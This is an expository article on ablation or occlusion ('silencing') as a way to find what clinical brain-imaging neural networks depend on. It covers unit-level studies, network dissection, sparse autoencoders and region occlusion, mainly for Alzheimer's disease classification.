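# Silencing parts of a clinical brain-imaging model to find what it depends on

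## What silencing is and what it is meant to show

Silencing is a method for finding out what a trained neural network depends on. An investigator holds one part of the network or its input at a fixed or uninformative value, leaves the rest unchanged, and measures how much worse the predictions become. Researchers also call this ablation or lesioning, and usually call it occlusion when the silenced part is a patch or an anatomical region of an input image. In clinical brain imaging, the network takes a scan and returns an output such as a diagnosis or an age estimate, and the investigator wants to know which parts of the brain that output depended on.

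The finished network offers little help with this because it consists of a great many adjustable numbers, none of them labelled. Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026), in *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, point to a particular need in healthcare to extract anything of scientific or clinical value that a model may have learned in training. The model may instead have learned an accidental pattern in the data. Their survey covers about 409 neuroimaging studies from 2017 to 2025 that applied an explanation method.

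### Networks, loss and the test set

A network consists of layers, and each layer consists of units. A unit here means any element that outputs a number, including the input values themselves. In a simple layer, a unit multiplies every number from the layer before by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed curve. In the notation of *Deep Learning and Bayesian Deep Learning Based Gender Prediction* (2020), slightly simplified, unit k of layer l+1 outputs

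A_k(l+1) = sgm( W_k · A(l) + b_k )

where A(l) is the list of outputs from layer l, W_k holds the unit's weights, b_k is its bias, and sgm is the sigmoid, a curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

Networks for images are mostly convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and records the response at every position, producing a new image called a feature map. The photograph classifier examined in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) has 96 such filters in its first layer, each 7 by 7 pixels. In what follows, a filter and its feature map count as one unit, since investigators usually silence them together.

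Training sets the network's weights. In *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022) divide it into four steps: the network computes an output for a training example, a formula expresses the gap between the output and the true label as a single number called the loss, a backward calculation finds how the loss would change with each weight, and an update rule adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Accuracy, the share of cases the network gets right, is easier to understand than loss but coarser, because it changes only when a prediction switches from one diagnosis to another.

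Researchers then judge the trained network on a test set, made up of scans from people who were not used in training. This separation is easy to get wrong with brain scans because many volunteers return for several visits. If one person's scans are in both the training and test sets, the network can score well by recognising the person. *Leakage* is the general name for test information reaching the training stage. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease* (2019) lists published networks with suspected leakage, and three that it marks as clear cases had accuracies of 0.96 to 0.99. *Self-Supervised Pretext Tasks for Alzheimer's Disease Classification using 3D Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) raises the same concern about five earlier studies that do not explain their split. Leakage also affects silencing, because a part may look important on a leaky test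 set when it helps identify individuals.

### The scans and the disease

Structural MRI produces a three-dimensional image of anatomy made of small cubes called voxels. Some networks take this image with little processing. Others take a gray matter map, in which software has estimated how much of each voxel is gray matter, the tissue that holds most nerve-cell bodies. Researchers usually warp the scans into a common space first. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues stress the importance of this step because it brings a given brain region to roughly the same position in every person, so an investigator can silence "the left hippocampus" in a thousand scans with one mask.

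Functional MRI records brain activity over time. Researchers often use these recordings to compute a functional connectivity matrix, a table with one correlation for each pair of brain regions, showing how strongly their activity rises and falls together. EEG records voltage at electrodes on the scalp. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues describe an EEG network whose input is 64 electrodes by 78 time points, or 4,992 numbers. An investigator could silence an electrode, a stretch of time, or both.

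Most of the evidence comes from Alzheimer's disease, because much is known about where it damages the brain. The disease leaves deposits of two proteins, amyloid and tau, and the brain loses tissue. This atrophy typically begins in the medial temporal lobe, the inner side of the temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex and supports memory. *The Role of Magnetic Resonance Spectroscopy (MRS), Diffusion‐Tensor‐Imaging (DTI) and Structural MRI* reports that atrophy on MRI usually appears early in the entorhinal cortex and hippocampus, then in wider frontal, parietal and temporal cortex along with the thalamus and cingulate gyri, and late in the cerebellum and occipital cortex. There is some disagreement about which regions change first, as *Rostral Associations of MRI Atrophy of the Amygdala and Entorhinal Cortex* finds that the amygdala and entorhinal cortex change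 before the hippocampus.

Not all patients follow this pattern. In *The heterogeneity of regional cortical atrophy in early Alzheimer's disease*, Page, Suseelan and colleagues (2025) grouped 1,124 people with Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment (a measurable decline in people who can still live independently) by where their atrophy was worst. They found other subtypes besides the medial-temporal one. Atrophy is also not specific to Alzheimer's disease, so a network that responds to a small hippocampus is detecting a real change that other conditions can also cause.

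### The silencing effect

The quantity at the centre of the method is a subtraction:

silencing effect of part i = L(part i silenced) − L(nothing silenced)

L is the average loss over the test set, and both terms use the same people and the same frozen weights. A positive value means the network did worse without the part.

This example uses an invented model with two inputs. Input x₁ is 1 if a person's hippocampus has shrunk and 0 if not, and x₂ is the same for the outer temporal cortex. The model's output is 0.8·x₁ + 0.2·x₂, and an output above 0.5 counts as a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. The loss is the squared difference between the output and the true diagnosis (1 or 0). Silencing an input means replacing each person's value with the average over the four test people, which is 0.5 for x₁ and 0.75 for x₂.

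| Person | x₁ | x₂ | True diagnosis | Output, nothing silenced | Output, x₁ silenced | Output, x₂ silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| Average loss | | | | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.0125 |

The silencing effect of the hippocampus input is 0.21 − 0.01 = 0.20. For the temporal cortex input it is 0.0125 − 0.01 = 0.0025, which is eighty times smaller. Accuracy falls from four out of four to three out of four when the hippocampus input is silenced, but doesn't change when the temporal cortex input is silenced, so measuring only accuracy would miss the smaller effect. The effects also depend on the replacement value. If x₂ were replaced with zero instead of the average, its effect would be 0.01.

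Silencing part of a model can improve its performance. In *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025) silenced parts of networks that find and name objects in photographs. In one network, setting a random 30% of the weights in one late attention component to zero raised the score for classification, the naming half of the task, by 1.3 percentage points.

Silencing differs from what most machine-learning papers call an "ablation study", which means building the network without some component and training it afresh, usually to show that the component was worth adding. Silencing is done to a network that has already been trained, and the two procedures can give very different results. When the developers of the oldest of Hütten and colleagues' three networks removed the entire encoder (the half that processes the image) before training, precision fell by 3.9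 percentage points. When Hütten and colleagues zeroed half the attention weights in the encoder of the finished network, a measure of how well the predicted boxes fit the objects fell by 39 points. The measures differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but a gap of that size is what one would expect if a network can learn to manage without a part it never had, but comes to rely on a part it was trained with.

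### From brain lesions to covered-up photographs

The reasoning is older than computers. Pierre Flourens, a French physician, removed parts of animals' brains to see what abilities they lost. Without the cerebellum, they lost balance and coordination, according to *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?*. In 1861 Paul Broca examined the brain of a dead patient who could say only the syllable "tan", and found damage in the left frontal lobe. *History, citoarchitecture and neurophysiology of human and non human primates' parietal lobe* reports that Broca then held the damaged region responsible for speech.

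Lesions provide a causal link that brain imaging does not. In *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy*, Joutsa, Lipsman and colleagues (2023) explain that imaging identifies regions that take part in a function, while lesions identify regions the function needs. They add a limit that also applies to networks. Even if damage to X is sufficient to impair Y, damage elsewhere may impair Y as well.

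Natural lesions vary in size and cause, and the brain reorganises around them. *A probabilistic map of motor and cognitive functions* notes that even in the founding cases, the brains Broca described, modern MRI showed larger and more medial damage than he had reported. Lesions are much easier to study in a trained network. The investigator chooses the exact borders of the lesion, can undo it, and can repeat it on every test case, and frozen weights do not adapt to the damage.

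According to Hütten and colleagues, Allen Newell brought the word "ablation" into engineering, arguing that even the builders of a complex system often don't know what each component contributes. Mozer and Smolensky gave an early and clear statement of the idea for neural networks in *Skeletonization*, work they also published in 1989 as *Using Relevance to Reduce Network Size Automatically*. They wanted to trim networks, so they needed to know which units they could spare. They defined a unit's relevance as the error without it minus the error with it. This is the formula above, except that they computed it on the training set.

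Large weights don't always mean that a unit has much influence. Mozer and Smolensky list several reasons why a unit with large outgoing weights may have little. Its effects can cancel out, the units it feeds may already be near the flat end of their curve, or it may output nearly the same value all the time. They also trained a small network with four inputs whose correlations with the correct answer were 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.0. The first input was enough to solve the task, but the trained weights (3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01, averaged over 100 runs) followed the correlations, as though the second and third inputs mattered too. Relevance was 5.36 for the first input and close to zero for the others.

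Computing relevance takes a full pass through the data for every unit, which required a lot of computation at the time and still does with three-dimensional scans. Mozer and Smolensky therefore gave each unit a strength from 1 (working normally) to 0 (silenced) and estimated the effect of silencing it from the slope of the error at 1. This use of a slope connects silencing to the other large family of explanation methods, which are based on gradients. A gradient-based heatmap shows how the output would respond to a very small change in each input value, whereas silencing removes the signal and records the result.

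Silencing a part and estimating its effect from the slope can give different answers. In one of Mozer and Smolensky's networks, one hidden unit handled a general rule that covered fifteen of sixteen cases, and another handled the single exception. With the usual squared error, the exception unit scored slightly higher than the rule unit (0.033 against 0.029), because the slope of that error shrinks to zero as the output approaches its target. With an error that grows in proportion to the distance from the target, the rule unit scored much higher (1.49 against 0.17). Munroe, da Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, describe a related weakness of gradient heatmaps: where the output has levelled off, the gradient is near zero, so the map can miss features that would change the predicted class. Silencing also has a weakness, since a scan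 with a region removed may be unlike anything the network was trained on.

Zeiler and Fergus applied the idea to images. They slid a grey square across a photograph and, at each position, recorded the probability the network gave the correct label. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if the ball in the picture stayed visible, the network predicted "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature map in the top convolutional layer responded to the lettering, but the probability of the correct label fell most when the square covered a wheel. A part can respond strongly without being the one the answer depends on, which is the same distinction Joutsa and colleagues made.

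Brain researchers adopted the procedure with few changes. *Multi-modal deep learning and explainable AI for predicting multiple dementia-related neuropathologies* replaces the square with a cube of 3 by 3 by 3 voxels set to zero, moves it through the whole brain, and averages the resulting maps over 100 test subjects. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed that 26 existing methods all simulate the removal of a feature, and differ only in how they remove it, which model behaviour they track, and how they summarise the result. The three researchers trace the logic to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in all but one circumstance and attributes any difference in outcome to that circumstance.

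### Use, information and disease

If silencing the hippocampus makes a network's predictions much worse, three separate questions need answers before we can draw a conclusion about Alzheimer's disease. They are whether the model uses the hippocampus, whether the hippocampus carries information about the diagnosis, and whether the disease alters it.

Silencing shows only what the one trained model uses. A feature can be informative even if the model hardly uses it, as in the invented example above. Labelling each person with a shrunken temporal cortex a patient would be right for three of the four people, so x₂ carries information. But the model barely needs x₂, because it can classify people using x₁.

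Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same split in real data. Using survey records of 25,535 people, they trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. They then divided the credit for the predictions among the features in two ways. The method that broke the correlations between features gave body mass index no credit, which is right because it was not an input to the model. The method that kept the correlations gave it some credit, which is also defensible because body mass index is correlated with features that were inputs.

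The better explanation depends on its purpose. Chen and colleagues favour one that is faithful to the model when a bank customer wants to know why an algorithm refused a loan. For biology, they favour one that shares credit among correlated inputs. They took gene measurements from leukaemia patients, picked 40 of 1,000 genes to determine a simulated drug response, and trained a type of regression that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The ranking that shared credit among correlated genes recovered more of the true 40 than the ranking faithful to the model. Silencing is about as faithful to the model as a method can be, so this result is a reason for concern about using it to find disease regions.

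A model can also use inputs that have no statistical link to the diagnosis. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that even an optimal model may rely on such inputs, called suppressors, to cancel noise in other inputs.

Silencing a part does not show whether the disease alters it. A model may depend on age because age reveals much about who has dementia, even though dementia does not change a person's age. Conversely, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues warn that a network may diagnose Alzheimer's disease from the medial temporal lobe alone, even though the disease may also damage the frontal lobe. A silencing effect near zero is therefore weak evidence that a region is healthy, especially when another region can supply the same information. Finding out whether the disease alters a region requires measuring it in patients and comparable healthy people, or tracking it as the illness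 progresses.

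## Silencing units inside the network

A network's hidden units hold the intermediate results it computes from a scan to reach a diagnosis. Silencing the units one at a time shows which of these results the diagnosis depends on. But hidden units have no anatomical names, so if silencing filter 212 of the fifth layer doubles the loss, the investigator still has to find out what that filter responds to in a brain.

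### One unit at a time

The procedure is a loop:

1. Run the test set through the intact network and record the loss, overall and separately for each diagnosis.
2. Choose a layer and one unit in it.
3. Hold that unit's output at a fixed value, usually zero, for every scan.
4. Run the test set again and record the same losses.
5. Subtract the losses from step 1 to get the silencing effects.
6. Restore the unit, take the next one, and continue to the end of the layer.

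There are two common ways to do step 3. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, fixed the unit's output directly. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, set the unit's weights and bias to zero. The two methods usually have the same effect, but many networks rescale each feature map after the filter has run (batch normalization), so a filter with zero weights can still pass on a nonzero constant. The choice of constant also matters. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing feature maps at their average harmed the network more than fixing them at zero.

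With U units and N test scans, the loop takes (U + 1) × N forward passes, where a forward pass is one run of one scan through the network. For an invented network with 512 filters in its last convolutional layer, 400 test scans and a tenth of a second per pass, silencing that layer's filters would take 205,200 passes, or just under six hours. An 11-layer network that Morcos and colleagues used for small photographs has 2,816 feature maps. A brain network of that size would need about 31 hours with the same number of scans and time per pass. The investigator can save much of this time by storing the outputs of the layers before the silenced one, because silencing doesn't change them.

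Recording the loss of accuracy for each diagnosis matters even when there are only two. Suppose a network correctly classifies 85 of 100 patients and 85 of 100 healthy people. With one unit silenced, it diagnoses disease less often and correctly classifies 70 patients and 97 healthy people. Overall accuracy falls only from 85% to 83.5%, but the network misses twice as many patients.

### The dispute over selective units

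A tempting way to avoid the loop is to look for units that respond to one class and assume that they are the important ones. Morcos and colleagues tested this assumption. They scored each unit with an index borrowed from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

μ_max is the unit's average output for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average output across the other classes. The score ranges from 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class to 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

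They then silenced units in three networks, which classified handwritten digits, small colour photographs and a large collection of ordinary photographs. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from silencing it was 0.095, close to zero. In the small-photograph network it was −0.428, so silencing the more selective feature maps tended to do less damage. Nearly all of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the third network, too, selective units were no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that explanations built around highly selective units may mislead, though they had measured selectivity for whole classes and not for features such as an edge or a wheel.

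Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment on two standard photograph classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet18, and scored every class separately. In a version of AlexNet trained to recognise 365 types of place, one unit responded to beds. Silencing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Silencing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, silencing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

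Both results can hold because the test set had 200 photographs per class, so 23 points on youth hostels is 46 photographs out of 73,000, which hardly changes the average. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to the overall damage from silencing it. They also found that the more selective a unit was, the more silencing it harmed the worst-affected class.

This measure can mislead because the largest of 365 noisy drops in accuracy will look substantial even if the unit does nothing in particular. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues mixed the units of a layer by a random rotation, silenced one direction in the mixture, and rotated back. They then searched for the worst-affected class in the same way, and the damage was smaller than from silencing individual units. They also silenced units in sequence, choosing at each step the one that hurt a given class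 most. Silencing five units removed about 28% of that class's accuracy on average, and silencing ten removed more than 40%, while silencing the same number of randomly chosen units made a negligible difference.

Averaging the test loss over all patients can hide the effect of silencing a unit, even when a network has two large classes, Alzheimer's patients and healthy people, rather than hundreds of small ones. If a unit mainly helps the network classify patients whose atrophy spares the medial temporal lobe, silencing it may barely change the average loss. The natural remedy is to split the test loss by atrophy subtype as well as by diagnosis.

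Other experiments left the question of selectivity unsettled. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos describe one study in which silencing several units together made selectivity look beneficial, and another in which units tuned to the orientation of edges mattered more than untuned ones. They attribute some of the conflict to redundancy, but their more basic objection is that silencing a selective unit shows only whether a trained network needs that unit, not whether the network needed to learn selective units at all. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes how they addressed this by training networks with a penalty on selectivity. In a follow-up, the less selective networks performed better on corrupted images.

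*Identifying specular highlights* supports the narrower point that a unit's apparent role is a poor guide to its importance. The study silenced each neuron in turn in a network trained to find shiny reflections on surfaces, and tested each damaged version on 15,000 images. What a neuron resembled, such as an edge detector, explained at most 3% of the variation in the loss from silencing it.

### Uneven damage, large weights and retraining

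A network depends on some units much more than others. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) silenced units in a digit classifier with only 20 units in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second. The intact network classified 94.6% of the test digits correctly. Silencing one first-layer unit lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, mostly because the network could no longer recognise 1, 4, 7 and 9. Silencing another lowered it by only 1.4 points, and silencing any one of three others had a similarly small effect. The easiest unit to interpret served the digit 1 almost exclusively, but silencing it lowered accuracy by a middling 11.6 points. Silencing one unit lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7.

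Meyes and colleagues also damaged a much larger photograph classifier, VGG-19, and then retrained it. After they removed up to 80% of the filters in one convolutional layer, a single round of retraining restored most of the lost accuracy. A unit may therefore be unnecessary for the task even if silencing it greatly reduces accuracy, and a second network trained on the same scans may have no similar unit.

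Using weights to judge importance would take far less computation than the silencing loop, since reading them requires no forward passes. Meyes and colleagues found that the units whose incoming weights had moved furthest from their random starting values tended to be important. Zhou and colleagues found that the sum of a unit's absolute weights predicted both overall damage and damage to the worst-affected class. This result is in slight tension with Mozer and Smolensky's earlier warning that large weights can have little influence.

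In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested the idea at a finer scale. They use "neuron" to mean the weight of a single connection, so setting one to zero does much less than silencing a whole unit. They ranked the weights of photograph classifiers by size and by how much accuracy fell when they zeroed each one. The top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by about 25% at most, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

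As a group, however, the largest weights mattered. When Chen, Yin and colleagues added the same small amount to every weight in the top tenth of a ResNet-18, accuracy fell by 45 points, compared with 6 points for a random tenth. Zeroing the top tenth caused damage that 20 rounds of retraining couldn't repair, and a finer search traced this to a narrow band around the largest 0.1%. The overlap figure is less certain, because removing one weight from a large network changes accuracy by an amount close to noise, and the experiment includes no estimates of variance. For a brain-imaging network, it might be reasonable to use weight size to choose which units to silence first, but silencing them is still necessary to test whether the model depends on them.

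### From a unit back to the scan

Once the loop has found an important unit, the investigator has to work out what in the images it responds to. The usual method is network dissection. The investigator runs many images through the network and keeps those that activate the unit most. For each image, a program enlarges the unit's feature map to the image's size and marks the area where the response exceeds a threshold. A person can then look at the marked areas and try to name what they have in common.

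If the images come with outlines of known objects, a program can name what each unit responds to. It compares the marked area with each outline by intersection over union, which is their shared area divided by the total area they cover. Zhou and colleagues matched units against 1,198 visual concepts in this way. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports units in a scene classifier that match a wide range of objects, although its training data did not label those objects. The paper combines this naming with experiments that switch the units on and off.

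The matches can be loose. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that even in the network with the most nameable units, only a small fraction of units score above 4% for any concept. If the two areas are equal in size, a score of 4% means that the overlap is less than a twelfth of each. The paper also argues that network dissection cannot show whether removing a unit would affect how the network handles the concept, and calls for ablation to find out.

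The naming step has a clinical precedent in mammography. In *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification*, Wu, Peck and colleagues (2018) retrained four photograph classifiers to tell whether a patch of a mammogram contained cancer. Their AUCs were between 0.86 and 0.89. AUC is the chance that a network scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. Two breast radiologists and a medical physicist then described the patches that most activated units in the late convolutional layers.

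The experts described 134 units, and many of their descriptions matched the standard vocabulary radiologists use for mammograms. Some units responded to masses with spiky edges, some to calcifications and some to fatty breast tissue, even though the training labels recorded only whether cancer was present. One unit responded to the pectoral muscle, which has no entry in that vocabulary. Others responded to mixtures, such as masses together with calcifications, or to features with no clear link to cancer. Wu and colleagues had picked some of the units because cancer dominated their top patches, so the 134 are not a fair sample of the networks. They also never silenced a unit, so their work doesn't show whether any diagnosis depended on the spiky masses or the muscle.

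In brain imaging, the closest equivalent comes from networks that outline tumours on MRI. *Demystifying Brain Tumour Segmentation Networks* (2019) applied network dissection to them and found individual filters that corresponded to recognisable concepts. Munroe and colleagues list grey matter, white matter and swelling among these concepts, and note separate filters for the whole tumour and its core. Here too, the evidence comes from matching filters to concepts, without testing what happens when a filter is removed.

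There appear to be no published studies that silence hidden units one at a time in a network trained on patients' scans, although a short literature search can miss such work. Searching is harder because "ablation" often refers to something else. *Pretraining for Large-Scale Functional Connectome Fingerprinting Supports Generalization and Transfer Learning*, for instance, has a section on ablation in a model of functional connectivity, but it zeroes rows and columns of the input matrix, not hidden units. The evidence on silencing single units therefore comes almost entirely from networks trained on digits and photographs.

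Alzheimer's disease would make the naming step harder than tumours do. A tumour is present or absent, and someone can draw its outline. Every brain has a hippocampus, so a unit whose marked area covers the hippocampus may be responding to its shrinkage, its ordinary shape, or the fluid beside it. To distinguish these, the investigator would have to compare the unit's output in people of the same age with large and small hippocampi. Deep layers also give only coarse locations. If a scan has 96 voxels per side and the network halves its resolution four times, the resulting feature maps have 6 cells per side, and each cell covers a block 16 voxels wide. An advantage of brain scans over photographs is that they can be aligned to a common space, so the investigator can average a unit's feature map over hundreds of people and compare the result with an atlas.

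Researchers can also learn what a unit responds to by deliberately changing the images. In *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*, Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025) altered photographs in several ways at once and calculated how much of each unit's variation came from each alteration. They then silenced the most sensitive units to check the result. The same approach could distinguish a unit that responds to hippocampal size from one that responds to image contrast, if someone can alter a scan realistically in one respect at a time.

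### Whether a unit has one meaning

Naming a unit makes sense only if it represents one concept. For years many researchers doubted that units do, partly because a much-cited unit in a photograph classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few units represents unrelated concepts in the same ones. If a brain-imaging model did this, silencing one unit could remove both a hippocampal measurement and information about the skull, and the measured effect would combine the two losses.

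Evidence from late 2026 makes this less of a worry. In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative outputs, taken separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and Cammarata could not yet explain 2–4%. The audits are preliminary, and the percentages depend on how strong a response must be to count and how broadly one defines a job.

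Cammarata's results for image networks are more relevant to scans. Researchers had found almost no units they could interpret in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older photograph classifier. Cammarata retrained it with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the units in that layer easy to interpret. Whether a brain-imaging network has interpretable units may therefore depend much on its design. Nobody has settled this for networks trained on scans, which also vary far less than photographs.

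*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates a language model's neurons and what each neuron adds to the model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. The inputs that activate this neuron make it look as though it has two unrelated jobs, but it contributes the same thing in both cases. This suggests that the scans that most activate a unit may be a misleading guide to its role, and that the investigator should also check which way the unit pushes the diagnosis.

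A unit with one meaning can still be one of many doing the same work. Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong, even though most of those neurons represent related concepts. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse, meaning that few of them matter at any one moment. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) checked this across 23 language models by silencing the weaker neurons for each word or word fragment until the loss had risen by 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to stay on fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Silencing one neuron at a time in such a model would mostly produce effects too small to measure, however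 clear each neuron's meaning.

### Features spread over many units

A sparse autoencoder takes a different approach to the problem of mixed or scattered meanings. It is a small second network that learns to rewrite a layer's output as a sum of a few patterns, each of which can involve many units. If h is the list of outputs from the layer, a common version computes

a = W_enc · (h − b_pre) + b_enc

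z = the k largest positive entries of a, with the rest set to zero

ĥ = W_dec · z + b_pre

and adjusts its weights until ĥ is close to h. Each entry of z is a feature. To silence feature j inside the original network, the investigator subtracts z_j times the j-th column of W_dec from h, and lets the later layers run on the altered list. This removes one pattern across all the units at once.

Researchers developed these tools mainly because single neurons in language models looked uninterpretable. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, weakened that case by finding that neurons describe a language model's computations as sparsely as autoencoder features do. However, Nerrise, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *GeoSAE*, tested an autoencoder directly on a brain-scan model, BrainIAC. BrainIAC is a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose network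 trained on a very large set of unlabelled data, in this case more than 85,000 brain MRI scans.

BrainIAC summarises a scan as 768 numbers in each of its 12 layers. Nerrise and colleagues trained autoencoders with 1,536 possible features on those numbers, using 13,218 scans from 1,974 people. With the standard method, only 23 features in the ninth layer ever became active. They therefore added a penalty that encourages similar scans to have similar values of a, which raised the number to 161.

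Next they labelled each feature by the clinical variable it followed most closely. Age is a serious complication here, because older people have both more atrophy and more Alzheimer's disease. They removed its influence with a partial correlation:

ρ = (r_fd − r_fa · r_da) / (√(1 − r_fa²) · √(1 − r_da²))

where r_fd is the rank correlation between feature and diagnosis, r_fa between feature and age, and r_da between diagnosis and age. With invented correlations of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the result is about 0.13, so more than half of the apparent link to the diagnosis disappears. Without this step, Nerrise and colleagues could not label a single feature as related to Alzheimer's disease, because every one followed age more closely than diagnosis.

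Among 926 people with mild cognitive impairment, 343 of whom later developed Alzheimer's disease, the 16 most frequently active features predicted who would develop it with an AUC of 0.746. To locate each feature in the brain, Nerrise and colleagues took the 50 scans that activated it most and traced which parts the model had given weight to. Two of the four most predictive features mapped to the hippocampus and its surroundings. When they applied the autoencoder unchanged to an Australian group of 690 people, the sizes of the 16 features' responses closely matched those in the original group (correlation 0.97).

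They then removed features by category. Removing the Alzheimer's-related features lowered the AUC by 0.017, and removing those linked to other conditions, such as diabetes and depression, lowered it by 0.003. Nerrise and colleagues say this confirms that the Alzheimer's features are "necessary" for the prediction, which seems too strong a claim for such a small drop. Seven Alzheimer's-related features predicted well by themselves, with an AUC of 0.720, but other features could evidently supply most of the same information.

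The removal also took place outside BrainIAC. The features were inputs to a separate logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of them into a probability, and BrainIAC itself ran unchanged. The experiment therefore shows which features help predict the disease, but not whether BrainIAC depends on them. Testing that would require subtracting the features inside the network and running its remaining layers.

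Plausible anatomy is only partial reassurance, because explanation methods can produce sensible-looking results from networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) lists sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses among the methods with this problem. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner. A standard analysis found voxels that appeared to respond, because it tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests. Anyone who silences 512 filters and reports the largest effect risks the same error. An easy check on the naming step is to repeat it on a copy of the network with random weights and count how many units seem to have a meaning there.

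## Silencing regions, channels and scan types in the input

Most clinical studies avoid the naming problem by silencing part of the input instead of a hidden unit. If the scans are aligned, researchers can use an atlas to name each position before the experiment starts. The method also works without access to the network's weights, which Munroe and colleagues list as an advantage, since anyone who can feed scans to a model and read its predictions can use it.

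However, an atlas gives only the location of a silenced region, so the result doesn't show which property of the tissue the network was using. The same limit applies to finding a hidden unit that responds to the hippocampus.

### A cube that slides through the scan

The simplest version ignores anatomy until the map is finished. Yang, Rangarajan and Ranka (2018), in *Visual Explanations From Deep 3D Convolutional Neural Networks for Alzheimer's Disease Classification*, describe how it works on one person's scan:

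1. Run the intact scan through the network and record the probability of Alzheimer's disease.
2. Choose a voxel and cover the cube of 7 by 7 by 7 voxels around it.
3. Run the altered scan and record the new probability.
4. Store the absolute difference between the two probabilities at that voxel.
5. Restore the scan, move to the next voxel and repeat.

The result is a heatmap as large as the scan. Making it is slow because a scan with 110 voxels per side has 1,331,000 voxels, and each needs its own forward pass. Moving the cube in larger steps avoids most of these passes. *Multi-modal deep learning and explainable AI for predicting multiple dementia-related neuropathologies* moves a cube 3 voxels wide without overlap, which would take about 51,000 passes on a scan of that size.

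Taking the absolute difference also discards the direction of the change. If covering one cube lowers the predicted probability of disease and covering another raises it by the same amount, both cubes get the same score, though only the first held evidence for the disease.

Yang and colleagues found two further problems with the cube. It often covers half of one tissue and half of another, so nobody can say which half caused the change, and it tests only one size of area. They replaced the cubes with segments, which a program finds by grouping similar neighbouring voxels at up to 20 levels of detail, from large areas to small. At each level, they silenced every segment in turn and assigned the resulting change in probability to all the voxels in it. A voxel's final score was its average over the levels. The method took a few hundred passes per scan.

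Their data came from 47 patients and 56 healthy people, and they set aside eight of the scans for testing the heatmaps. The cube produced irregular blotches that matched no brain structure. The segments gave clean borders, and the lateral ventricle, a fluid-filled space that widens as the brain shrinks, stood out most. The cerebral cortex, a thin, folded sheet spread over the whole brain, hardly showed up. The program had cut it into many pieces, so silencing one left the others in place. Yang and colleagues concluded that their method underestimates how much a network relies on the cortex. A gradient-based map of one of the same networks did mark most of the cortex.

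### Cubes and atlas regions on the same network

An atlas divides the brain into more natural pieces. The investigator silences every voxel in one atlas region, records the change, and moves to the next. This also works for functional MRI. *Classifying Autism Spectrum Disorder Using the Temporal Statistics of Resting-State Functional MRI* applied it to maps of how closely each voxel's activity follows that of its neighbours. Silencing the precuneus, a region on the inner surface of the parietal lobe, harmed autism classification most in both a neural network and a simpler classifier.

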